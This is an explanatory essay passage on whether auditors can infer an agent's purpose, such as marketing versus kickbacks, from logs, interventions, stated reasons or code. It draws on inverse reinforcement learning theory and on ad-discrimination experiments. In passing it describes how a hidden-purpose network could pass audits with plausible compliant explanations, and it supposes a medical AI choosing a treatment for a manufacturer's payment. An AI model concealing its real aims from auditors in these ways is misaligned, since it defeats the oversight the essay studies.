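In practice, an auditor would use her knowledge of advertising, not the log, to dismiss most of these rewards as absurd. No plausible purpose gives a network 1,000 points for a returning visitor and takes away 1,000 otherwise. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) takes a more mechanical approach, predicting behaviour elsewhere from a centroid, which is roughly the average of the compatible rewards. That average may be a sensible basis for prediction even if it isn't anyone's purpose.

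### Two worlds with the same record

A short proof by Alpay and Alpay (2026) shows how badly any method must do when two purposes produce the same records. Their preprint, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, is about software that reads a person's diaries and messages. They ask whether a long enough archive would reveal which action the person prefers, and the argument applies equally to an auditor who has to name a purpose.

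Suppose that the network plans for marketing in one world and for kickbacks in another, and that every possible log has the same probability in both. The auditor may use any procedure to infer the purpose from the log, including one that involves chance. Let m be the probability that its answer is "marketing" and k the probability that its answer is "kickbacks". The procedure's only evidence is the log, so m and k are the same in both worlds. They add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. In the world where that answer is correct, the procedure fails to give it at least half the time.

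The auditor can reach this limit by tossing a coin to guess the purpose. Adding more entries of the same kind can't improve on that, because the proof holds for a log of any length.

The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds, not the average. An auditor who thinks that one network in ten takes kickbacks can answer "marketing" every time and expect to be right about 90% of the time, but she will be wrong about every network that takes them.

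The same reasoning applies when the two purposes produce logs that are mostly, but not entirely, alike. If the website's audience is mostly female one day in 100, there is a 74% chance that a 30-day log contains no such day, in which case both purposes would have produced the same entries. Any procedure for inferring the purpose from the log must therefore have an error rate of at least 37% under one of the two purposes. For a 300-day log, the minimum falls to about 2.5%.

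Alpay and Alpay do not claim to be the first to prove general results of this kind, and their proof is elementary. It depends on the assumption that the two worlds give every log the same probability. They name three things that could distinguish the worlds: a reliable statement of what the person prefers, an intervention, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds. For example, if bank records showed that the advertiser behind ad3 paid the most, the auditor could rule out a network that planned only for kickbacks, since it would have shown ad3.

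## What if the agent was mistaken, mixed its purposes or did not plan at all?

Real agents get facts wrong, want several things at once and often act without planning. Bank records showing that ad3 paid the most can rule out kickbacks as a network's purpose only if the network read the advertisers' offers correctly. Suppose the employee who collects the kickbacks misread the offers and thought ad2 paid the most. He would show ad2 in the hope of a kickback, and his log would match a compliant network's.

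### Showing ad2 without planning for marketing

All four networks in the table show ad2 to every visitor, but none of them chose ad2 by planning for marketing without using the visitor's gender.

| Network | Why it shows ad2 | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Someone once typed "ad2" into a settings file | When someone edits the file |
| Imitator | It copies a larger rival, which shows ad2 | When the rival changes its ad |
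| Careless kickback seeker | It thinks ad2 pays the most, but ad3 does | When it rereads the offers |
| Failed user of gender | A fault makes its program skip the lookup and fall back on ad2 | When a programmer fixes the fault |

The default and the imitator may still have a purpose. The person who edited the settings file may have studied the market first, and the imitator's manager may have decided that copying a successful rival was the cheapest way to find a good ad. In both cases somebody would have planned for marketing before the network picked the ad. An auditor who applies the cognitive definition has to decide how far back to look for a plan.

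We can also describe a system as if it had a purpose without claiming that it plans. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They think this description helps us predict, for instance, what bears might do as the climate changes. Similarly, if we describe the imitator as a marketer, we will predict its actions correctly while the rival markets well to a similar audience, but wrongly if the two audiences diverge.

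Carelessness can make a guilty agent look innocent. Suppose a rule forbids the network to choose ads for kickbacks, and the auditor knows that ad3 pays the largest kickback. If the network seeks kickbacks but carelessly chooses ad2, Audit flags [ad2] as a poor way to collect them. Under a "not for" rule, that flag counts as evidence that the network obeyed, even though it was trying to break the rule.

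Tschantz and colleagues admitted in 2011 that their model holds people to too high a standard and would miss violations of this kind. They advise investigating logs that no permitted purpose explains, but doing so wouldn't catch the careless kickback seeker, because marketing is a permitted purpose and it explains ad2.

### A poker player who may want to lose

A different belief can also make an action fit the opposite purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house of kings and tens with the five cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Alice must either call, so that the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it.

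Alice may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, because whatever increases her winnings reduces his.

Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them beats Alice. But he has been playing very confidently. If Alice goes by the cards, she will think she is winning, and if she goes by Bob's manner, she may think she is losing. Her best action depends on both her aim and her belief:

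| What Alice wants | She thinks Bob has the weaker hand | She thinks Bob has the two tens |
|---|---|---|
| To win the money | Call | Fold |
| To let Bob win | Fold | Call |

Alice calls, which rules out two of the four cases, but both aims and both beliefs remain possible. If we knew what she believed, we could work out what she wanted, and vice versa.

Most people would guess that Alice wants the money, since a player who expected the two tens would be ignoring odds of 989 to 1. That guess relies on Alice being good at judging odds, which her call does not show.

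We could normally learn more about Alice's purpose by watching her for longer. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a companion essay to the paper, accepts that her response to Bob's flirting, or her play after glimpsing his cards, would usually reveal what she wants. But it attributes this to assumptions that people share about one another. Without those assumptions, an agent could want love and yet behave in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. Such an agent would not seem human to us, but we could not discover its purpose by watching it.

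### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this claim. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a strategy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. If π is the agent's strategy, a pair (p, R) fits the agent when

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows the agent's policy π completely, so she can predict the agent in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching. They prove that even then, for every reward function, there is a planner that would produce π from it. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given works for all of them.

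Many reward functions can explain a rational agent's behaviour, but an auditor can rule some out by observing the agent in suitably different environments. This doesn't help if the agent may be irrational, because she can attribute each new action to a quirk in how it plans.

Applied to the compliant advertising network, their argument gives these explanations of the same strategy:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
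|---|---|---|
| Intended | The marketing scores | Picks the ad with the highest average score |
| Reversed | The marketing scores with a minus sign | Picks the ad with the lowest average score |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the strategy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for what the strategy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for what the strategy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

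The reversed network has the goal of driving customers away and pursues it as badly as possible. The anti-greedy network always acts against its own preferences. The indifferent network has no goal and follows a fixed default. The rule against redundant actions doesn't exclude the indifferent network, because that rule applies only to agents that plan.

These explanations look absurd, and scientists often rule out absurd explanations using Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

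Take any pair that fits the agent. A program that contains both the planner and the reward can apply one to the other and so produce the strategy, which takes only a few extra lines. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few lines.

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs each consist of the strategy with a short wrapper around it. So for each of them,

K(wrapper pair) ≤ K(π) + a few lines.

Together these mean that no explanation of the agent can be much simpler than the three wrapper pairs. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the intended one, because it only adds two minus signs.

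If an agent plans perfectly, the intended explanation could be roughly as simple as the wrappers, because "Show the ad with the highest marketing score" may be about the shortest way to write down the compliant network's strategy.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the intended explanation of a human to do worse than the indifferent one, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include how large the bias is for each product, while the indifferent explanation only lists what people paid.

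The claim about humans is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even the same person judges it differently on different occasions, so behaviour alone doesn't determine what is rational. The results about the wrappers depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation was a single character.

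Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest when we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three wrappers, but an opponent could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

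The choice of explanation matters to anyone who acts on it. For example, an assistant might infer a person's reward function from her behaviour alone and then try to maximise it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever this assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Assumptions that would choose between explanations

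An observer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming something about the planner, usually that the agent is rational, perhaps with some random error. This assumption rules out the reversed and indifferent explanations, but it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference. If someone misses the last train every Friday because she always underestimates the walk, the observer would conclude that she wants to miss it.

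Another approach is to learn the agent's biases along with its purpose. Filan (2020) interviewed the computer scientist Rohin Shah about a 2019 paper he co-wrote, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, which tries two ways of doing this. In one, the observer already knows the true reward for some tasks and uses them to learn how the agent plans. In the other, the learned planner has to stay close to a rational one.

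In a simple environment with simulated biases, the two algorithms did better than the standard assumption of perfect planning. But the first would require an auditor to have cases in which she already knew the network's purpose, and the second would still require her to assume that the network was nearly rational.

People's judgements of one another's motives often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes to extract these assumptions from people and use them to interpret behaviour. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which labelling a few examples would supply most of what is needed.

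In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one reader objected that a person's method of judging others is as hard to infer from behaviour as her preferences are. The essay's author agreed that it was no easier, but thought both problems could be solved. The shared assumptions are also about human beings, so they may help an auditor who suspects an employee of taking bribes, but they give her less reason for confidence about a piece of software.

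The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence from inside the agent can also show its purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs may call in the same hand, but anyone who reads them can see that one plays to win and the other to lose.

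This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the equivalent parts of a human brain. The commenter added that a person imagining someone else's point of view has a model of the other person's preferences as well as her own, and an observer would have to know which was which.

### An agent whose model of the world is unknown

Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment when she knows its goal but not its beliefs about how the world works. They assume that the agent maximises its expected reward and has correct beliefs about what each of its actions does in the environment where she has watched it.

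Their example is a medical AI whose goal is for patients to recover and which chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for them.

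B is not necessarily the answer, because the other 60% of patients have never had good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how they would respond to either treatment if they did, so the AI could believe anything about them. A already works for 20% of all patients, all of them in the group with good blood pressure, so the AI may expect it to work for between 20% and 80% of patients on the second drug. For B, the range is 40% to 100%.

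Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit the data exactly. Under one, the AI expects A to work for 20% of patients on the second drug and B for 80%, so it chooses B. Under the other, it expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, so it chooses A.

The data do limit the AI's preference. B's expected advantage over A can be no lower than 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and no higher than 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With no data, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observer can be sure of B only if the whole range is above zero, which in this example requires

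(share of all patients with good blood pressure whom B cures) − (share whom A cures) > share of patients without good blood pressure.

Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so she can't be sure. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure and responded in the same way, the left side would have been 0.45 and the right side 0.1, and the AI would certainly have chosen B. With these cure rates, she can predict the choice if more than two-thirds of patients have good blood pressure.

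Weaker assumptions about the AI make the range wider. The table shows how much worse the AI could judge each treatment to be than the other.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | about −0.55 | about −0.88 |
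| It has its own measure of health, which is positive at least 90% of the time when the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The last row follows from a theorem that holds for any data. If nobody can say how the environment has changed, past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the AI's purpose and sees it give A to patients on the second drug. The AI may expect A to cure 80% of them and be doing its best for them. Or it may expect A to cure only 20% and have another reason for choosing it, such as a payment from A's manufacturer. As with Alice's call, the observer can't infer the purpose without knowing how well the AI expects A to work.

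Bellot and colleagues reach a similar result about fairness. On one definition, a decision is fair to a woman if the AI believes that she would have done equally well from it had she been a man. If 70% of women do well, the AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well as men, because the data don't show how any woman would have done as a man. Its behaviour therefore can never prove that it means to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

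### Two purposes at once

An agent may also have more than one purpose and plan for them one at a time. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with Yahoo's promise not to contact children for marketing. Suppose Yahoo renames games.yahoo.com as fun.yahoo.com because the new name is easier to market, then emails all the site's users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues say that Yahoo renamed the site for marketing but emailed the children for customer service, because customer service was the purpose it was planning for when it decided to email them. This seems right unless Yahoo renamed the site partly to have an excuse to email children, though the emails would be the same in either case.

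Purposes are harder to separate when the agent weighs them together. The standard method is a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose an advertising network gives weight w to its marketing scores and 1 − w to kickbacks. If ad2 is the best ad for both, the network shows ad2 whatever w is, so [ad2] fits every mixture.

Suppose instead that the kickbacks are 1 for ad1, 2 for ad2 and 5 for ad3. Without using gender, ad2 is worth 7w + 2(1 − w) and ad3 is worth 6w + 5(1 − w), so the network shows ad2 whenever w is above 3/4. Audit would pass this log even if kickbacks made up nearly a quarter of the network's motivation.

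The auditor can't always separate the purposes by asking whether the agent would have done the same thing without one of them. Under this test, the action was for a purpose if the agent would not have done it without that purpose. But when ad2 is the best ad for both marketing and kickbacks, the network would have shown it with only one of those purposes. The test then identifies neither purpose, although the network had both.

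Tschantz and colleagues show that the same test can also identify too many purposes. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to give a lecture in Washington. He has time to drive to either city but not both, so to attend both events he has to fly to both. For each event, driving there scores 2, flying scores 1 because it costs more, and not going scores 0.

These scores don't quite produce the choice that Tschantz and colleagues describe. Flying to both events is worth 1 + 1 = 2, the same as driving to one, and slightly less after discounting. But if flying scores 1.5, flying to both is worth about 3, so he will fly. The table shows what he would have done if there had been only one event.

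| If he had only | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting | Drives | Doesn't go |
| The lecture | Doesn't go | Drives |

He would not have taken either flight if he had only one event to attend. According to the test, each flight was therefore for both the meeting and the lecture, which would make the flight to New York partly a conference expense. Tschantz and colleagues find this counterintuitive. The conference might also refuse to pay for his flight to Washington, on the grounds that he would have driven if not for work. His employer would be even less willing to pay for it, since Washington is not on the way to New York.

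The test misleads because the meeting affects the flight only by leaving him no time to drive. Without the meeting, he would have time to drive, so the test shows that the meeting made him fly, but not that he flew to Washington to attend it. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that he flew for the lecture, under the constraint that the trip must not make him miss the meeting.

We can make this precise by holding his other journey fixed. Given that he is flying to New York for the meeting, he can only fly to Washington or stay away, and flying is better for the lecture, so the flight to Washington was for the lecture. The same reasoning shows that the flight to New York was for the meeting. This doesn't explain why he decided to attend both events. Driving to New York would have been the best plan for the meeting, but he could not then have reached Washington at all.

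If the conference's auditor used Audit, she would have to include the meeting in her model. If she tested his trip against the lecture alone, she would find driving worth 2 and flying worth 1.5, and would flag his flight even though he took it to give the lecture.

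## What evidence beyond the log can tell purposes apart?

When a log doesn't show which of two purposes an agent has, an auditor can change something that matters to only one of them and see whether the agent reacts. In the advertising example, marketing depends on how visitors respond to the ads, and kickbacks depend on what the advertisers pay. The auditor can therefore move the largest kickback from ad2 to ad1 without changing anything about the visitors.

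| | ad1 | ad2 | ad3 | Best ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing score without using gender | 6 | 7 | 6 | ad2 |
| Kickback before the change | 1 | 5 | 2 | ad2 |
| Kickback after the change | 5 | 1 | 2 | ad1 |

The compliant network keeps showing ad2, because nothing that affects marketing has changed. The kickback network switches to ad1, and Audit flags the new log.

This test assumes that the network hears about the new offers, believes them and doesn't suspect a trap. Suppose the auditor thinks that 10% of networks seek kickbacks and that 5% of those wouldn't react to the offers. If the network keeps showing ad2, her probability of kickbacks should fall from 10% to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.6%.

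A switch to ad1 could also have an innocent cause, such as market research that arrived the same week. To guard against coincidence, the auditor can toss a coin each morning to decide whether ad1 or ad2 pays more that day. The coin has nothing to do with market research, so a network that ignores kickbacks has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of showing the better-paying ad every day for 20 days.

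The size of the kickback matters if the network has mixed purposes. Suppose it gives weight w to marketing and 1 − w to kickbacks. After the change, ad1 is worth 6w + 5(1 − w) and ad2 is worth 7w + 1(1 − w), so the network switches only if w is below 0.8. If it keeps showing ad2, it could still give kickbacks a weight of up to 0.2.

If the network has a smaller interest in kickbacks, it takes a larger offer to reveal it. The network switches when ad1 pays more than ad2 by at least w/(1 − w), which is 9 if w is 0.9 and 99 if w is 0.99. The auditor can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If she knows it lies between 0 and 100, she tries a difference of 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and after ten tests she knows the threshold to within about 0.1.

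Amin and Singh's 2016 paper studies this kind of testing for reward functions in general, with a tester who chooses the environments in which she watches the agent. If she can freely choose the effects of the agent's actions, she can learn as much about its reward function as behaviour can reveal from a small number of well-chosen environments. The result assumes that the agent plans perfectly in every environment and keeps the same reward function throughout. A real auditor rarely has that much control over the environment, but she may need to change only one thing to tell two purposes apart.

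### Redesigning the choice

In a 2013 paper, Tschantz and colleagues suggest three ways to redesign an agent's environment. The redesigns are aimed at a scheme that Audit misses, in which the network signals gender after a compulsory lookup by showing ad2a to women and ad2b to men.

One remedy is to make sure only one strategy is optimal. If ad2b scored 6.9 instead of 7, showing it after the lookup would be worth 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, compared with 6.3 for ad2a. An exact audit would then flag the network the first time it showed a man ad2b, but an approximate audit might not, because the difference is only 0.09.

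The auditor could instead make the lookup optional and have it reduce the payoff. Showing ad2a at once would be worth 7, while looking up the visitor first would be worth 6.3, so Audit would flag the lookup itself. This also works when the network has only ad1 and ad3 and uses gender to show each visitor the more effective one. Under simulated ignorance, a lookup followed by either ad is worth 5.4, while showing either ad at once is worth 6.

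The auditor could also require the network to output its choice of ad2a or ad2b before the lookup, so that the choice can't depend on the result.

All three remedies require some control over the network's environment, and none of them detects the kickback network. If ad2a pays the most, that network will skip the lookup, commit to ad2a in advance and show it to everyone.

Goal recognition design, a branch of planning research, is closer to what the auditor needs. Researchers measure the longest series of actions an agent can take without revealing to an observer which of several goals it is pursuing, then look for changes to the environment that would shorten the series.

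For example, suppose a physician who owns an outside practice takes an X-ray, finds it unclear, and sends the record to the practice. The physician would take both actions whether planning for treatment or for profit. The two plans differ only after the practice's test has worked, and by then the record has already left the hospital.

Suppose the hospital offers a second practice, which the physician doesn't own and whose technique works 85% of the time instead of 80%. If his purpose is treatment, sending the record there is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 12 = 9.18, compared with 8.64 for his own practice. If his purpose is profit, his own practice is still best. The two purposes now share only one action, and the hospital can tell them apart by where he sends the record.

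This approach assumes that the observer has a complete list of possible goals and that the agent pursues its goal in the best way. The physician might send the record to his own practice for the patient's sake, because he believes that practice is better.

Removing an option can sometimes help distinguish the purposes too. If the auditor withdrew ad2, the kickback network in the original example would show ad3, which pays 2. With an even mix of visitors, ad1 and ad3 tie at 6 for the compliant network, so it could show either, and a log of [ad3] would not reveal which network produced it. If 60% of visitors were women, ad1 would score 6.6 and ad3 5.4, so the compliant network would show ad1 and the kickback network would show ad3.

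### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a similar test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that alternative were guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

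If someone guarantees the kickback network a payment of 5 whichever ad it shows, ad1 and ad3 become as good for it as ad2. This means it was showing ad2 to get the payment. The same guarantee would give a compliant network no reason to change its ad.

The definition also covers an agent with several reasons. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action as good as the one the agent chose. An example is a network that adds its marketing score to its kickback and shows ad2.

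| What someone guarantees | Value of ad1 | Value of ad2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| The kickback of 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 12 |
| The marketing score of 7 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 12 |
| Both | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |

Ad1 and ad3 each match ad2 only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so the network intended both. This test is better than asking whether the network would have shown ad2 without one of its purposes, which identifies neither purpose.

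So far the definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an auditor can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version as well, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its strategy when somebody fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a best strategy after every possible change to its environment.
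- It keeps its old strategy over an alternative only if the old one is strictly better.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches from its old strategy to a new one when somebody guarantees the outcomes that the old one would have produced. The agent always does what is best, so the new strategy must now be worth at least as much as the old one. The guarantee doesn't change the value of the old strategy, which would have produced those outcomes anyway. The new strategy with the guarantee is therefore at least as good as the old one was without it, which is what it means for the agent to have intended those outcomes.

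In the other direction, suppose the agent did intend the outcomes. If fixing them makes some alternative strictly better, the agent has to switch because it is optimal. If the alternative becomes only equally good, the second condition requires the switch.

This second condition matters in the advertising example. Guaranteeing the kickback makes all three ads worth 5 to the kickback network. If the network keeps showing ad2 by default, the behavioural test wrongly implies that the payment never affected its choice. Moving the kickback to ad1 avoids this problem, because ad1 is then worth 4 more than ad2. An auditor does better with a change that makes a different action best for the suspected purpose than with one that makes all the actions equally good for it.

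We can test Ward and colleagues' example of a recommender system in this way. The system earns a reward of 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches his taste, comedy or drama, and anything addictive, so the system can earn the same reward with either kind of video. Suppose it shows addictive videos, either to keep him watching or because their producer pays for the exposure. To find out which, we could give it a user who finds addictive videos no more tempting than any others. If its purpose was to keep the user watching, it would switch to comedy or drama. If its purpose was to earn the producer's money, it would keep showing addictive videos.

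The theorem also requires the observer and the agent to have the same model of the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An observer who knows that the pedestrian is his uncle might conclude that Louis ran him over on purpose. Checking every set of outcomes is also impractical, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, because even ten outcomes can be combined in 1,023 ways.

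### Asking for reasons and reading the program

Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with enough authority could require an agent to state its purpose or hand over the model it used for planning, and then use Audit to check whether that account fits the agent's actions.

A kickback network could pass this check by handing over a compliant network's marketing scores, since they make ad2 the best choice. But if more than two-thirds of its visitors later turned out to be women, the same scores would make ad1 the best choice, and continuing to show ad2 would contradict the network's explanation. A compelled explanation is therefore most useful when the auditor gets it early and can check it against later decisions. She also has to know what the network believes about its visitors, or it could excuse any mismatch by claiming to have different beliefs.

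Reading the program can be more direct, but it may not be enough. Suppose the program picks the ad with the highest number in a column called "priority". The network is choosing ads for marketing if the numbers come from market research, and for kickbacks if they come from the advertisers' payments. The code is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to find out where the numbers came from.

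### Testing whether a network uses gender

People who study web advertising usually can't examine the program or demand answers, but they can pose as visitors and see which ads they get. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) works out what researchers can learn this way about how a system uses information.

They first prove that no method can be certain. Suppose the auditor visits a website once as a woman and once as a man, and sees ad1 and then ad3. A network that would have shown ad1 and then ad3 to any two visitors produces the same record. So any method that ever reports that a network uses gender can be wrong, and so can any method that ever reports that it doesn't.

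But they also prove that using information is the same as a causal effect. For a system that involves chance, noninterference means that changing the protected information doesn't change the probabilities of the outputs. Tschantz and colleagues show that a system lacks this property if and only if, for some fixed values z of the other inputs,

P(ads | set gender to woman, z) ≠ P(ads | set gender to man, z).

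"Set" means that somebody chooses the value rather than finding visitors who already have it. Women and men who visit a website may also differ in what they read and buy, and the network might be responding to those differences.

This result allows an auditor to use the methods of medical trials. She creates many simulated visitors, randomly assigns each one a gender, treats them identically otherwise and compares the ads they see. Chance could put all the visitors who would have seen ad1 anyway into one group, but this is very unlikely with a large sample.

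*Information Flow Experiments on Personalized Ads and Ad Settings*, a set of slides by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, uses a small example to show how to calculate the chance. Of ten browsers, five had shown an interest in cars. Those five received 19, 22, 30, 30 and 31 car-related ads, or 132 in total. The other five received 0, 0, 2, 5 and 6, or 13 in total.

If the interest in cars had made no difference, any five of the ten browsers could equally well have been in the first group. There are 252 ways to choose five browsers from ten, and only the actual grouping gives a difference as large as 132 − 13 = 119. The probability of getting this result by chance is therefore 1/252, or about 0.4%.

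This method, called a permutation test, suits web advertising because it remains valid even if the mix of ads changes over time or one browser's ads affect another's. It assumes that the browsers were interchangeable before the experimenter treated them differently.

These experiments can detect that a network uses gender, but not why. They would find no effect in either the compliant network or the kickback network, because both show everyone ad2.

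### Who kept a job advertisement from women?

Datta, Tschantz and Datta built a tool called AdFisher to run such experiments on Google's advertisements (*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, 2015). At the time, Google's Ad Settings page let people see and change some of what Google had inferred about them, including their gender.

In May 2014, AdFisher started 1,000 simulated browsers, set the gender to female on half and male on the other half, and sent them all to the 100 most popular websites about employment. It then collected the ads that Google showed them on the *Times of India* website. The browsers ran in batches of ten, and AdFisher compared only browsers from the same batch, because the available ads change over time.

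AdFisher used machine learning to avoid guessing which ads might differ. It trained a program on the ads from 900 browsers to predict whether a browser was set to male or female, then tested it on the remaining 100. The program was right 93% of the time. A permutation test put the probability of getting such a result by chance below 0.00005, even after a correction for the number of experiments.

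The two ads that most strongly indicated a male browser were for a career coaching service that advertised executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group, or about 3.7 times per male browser and 0.6 times per female browser.

The finding was real but did not hold in every experiment. When Datta and colleagues ran the same experiment in July, the two ads appeared only 48 times, all to male browsers. That was too few for a significant result, probably because the test compares browsers and a few browsers could have received most of the 48. They also found no significant difference by gender among browsers that hadn't visited the employment websites.

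The experiment showed that the gender setting affected the ads, but Datta and colleagues couldn't say who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men. It might have targeted something that is more common among men. Or Google's software might have learned that men were more likely to click. If the coaching service had asked for men, Datta and colleagues would blame both it and Google if Google had made such targeting easy, but only the coaching service if it had got around Google's efforts to prevent discrimination.

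Tschantz and colleagues explained in 2014 why this kind of experiment can't separate Google from its advertisers. An experimenter can't see or control what advertisers tell Google, so she has to treat Google and the advertisers as a single system. Google might pass a visitor's gender to an advertiser, and the advertiser might then change its bid. The gender setting would affect the ad even if Google's own choice depended only on the bids.

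Another AdFisher experiment raised a question about purpose more directly. Half of the browsers visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse, and the other half did nothing. Ads for Watershed, a rehabilitation centre, then appeared 3,309 times in the first group and never in the second. The Ad Settings page showed no inferred interests for either group.

Google might have inferred that these visitors had a drug problem, or Watershed might have been advertising to people who had already visited the centre's website, which was among the 100. This practice is called remarketing. Datta and colleagues suspected it but couldn't confirm it. An experiment could test this by leaving Watershed's website off the list. If the ads continued, remarketing by Watershed couldn't explain them.

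Remarketing could still have been improper. Google's rules prohibited advertisers from remarketing based on sensitive information such as health, and Datta and colleagues thought the ads broke those rules.

### Why fewer women saw an ad about science careers

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) investigates why an advertising system might treat women and men differently. The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). The website advertised on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show its ad to everyone over 18, so the advertiser could not have caused a difference by targeting men.

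Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing the ad 45% more often. Lambrecht and Tucker compared several explanations.

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Women were less likely to click | Women who saw the ad clicked more often (0.167% against 0.131%) |
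| Fewer women were available to see it | Women used Facebook at least as much as men |
| The software had learned local prejudice | The gap was not significantly related to women's education, employment or equality in a country |
| Women cost more to reach | Advertisers paid more to reach women, especially at the ages where the gap was widest |

They concluded that cost was the reason. Facebook auctions each opportunity to show an ad, and retailers bid more for women because women make many household purchases. Suppose other advertisers would pay the equivalent of 15 cents a click to reach a man and 25 cents to reach a woman. A website that bids 20 cents for everyone will have its ad shown to men but not to women, even if nobody involved wants to keep the ad from women.

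The evidence for this is good but indirect. Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomise anything, and they collected the prices separately. Some of their negative results are also imprecise. For example, the ad's shortfall among women was about 139 people per age group larger in countries where more girls go to primary school, but the margin of error included no difference. They also counted the many countries with no data as not above the median.

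They also considered whether Facebook might have been trying to get equal numbers of clicks from different groups, which would mean showing the ad less often to people who click more. They rejected this because clicks varied greatly by age, from 2,327 among people under 25 to 628 among those 65 and over. But men and women had almost equal click totals (3,570 and 3,507), so the age comparison doesn't quite rule out that Facebook was trying to equalize clicks by gender.

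Randomising the bid by country would be a stronger test. If cost explains the gap, the gap should be smaller in countries assigned a bid of 60 cents than in those assigned 20 cents. The website raised its bid in 29 countries, but only where it had reached too few people, and these tended to be wealthy countries with expensive ads. Any difference between them and the other countries could have a cause other than the bid.

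Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the software's code would not have helped regulators foresee that it would show a STEM ad to fewer women. Regulators would probably have found a program that tried to keep advertisers' costs down. To predict the result, they would also have needed to know what retailers were paying.

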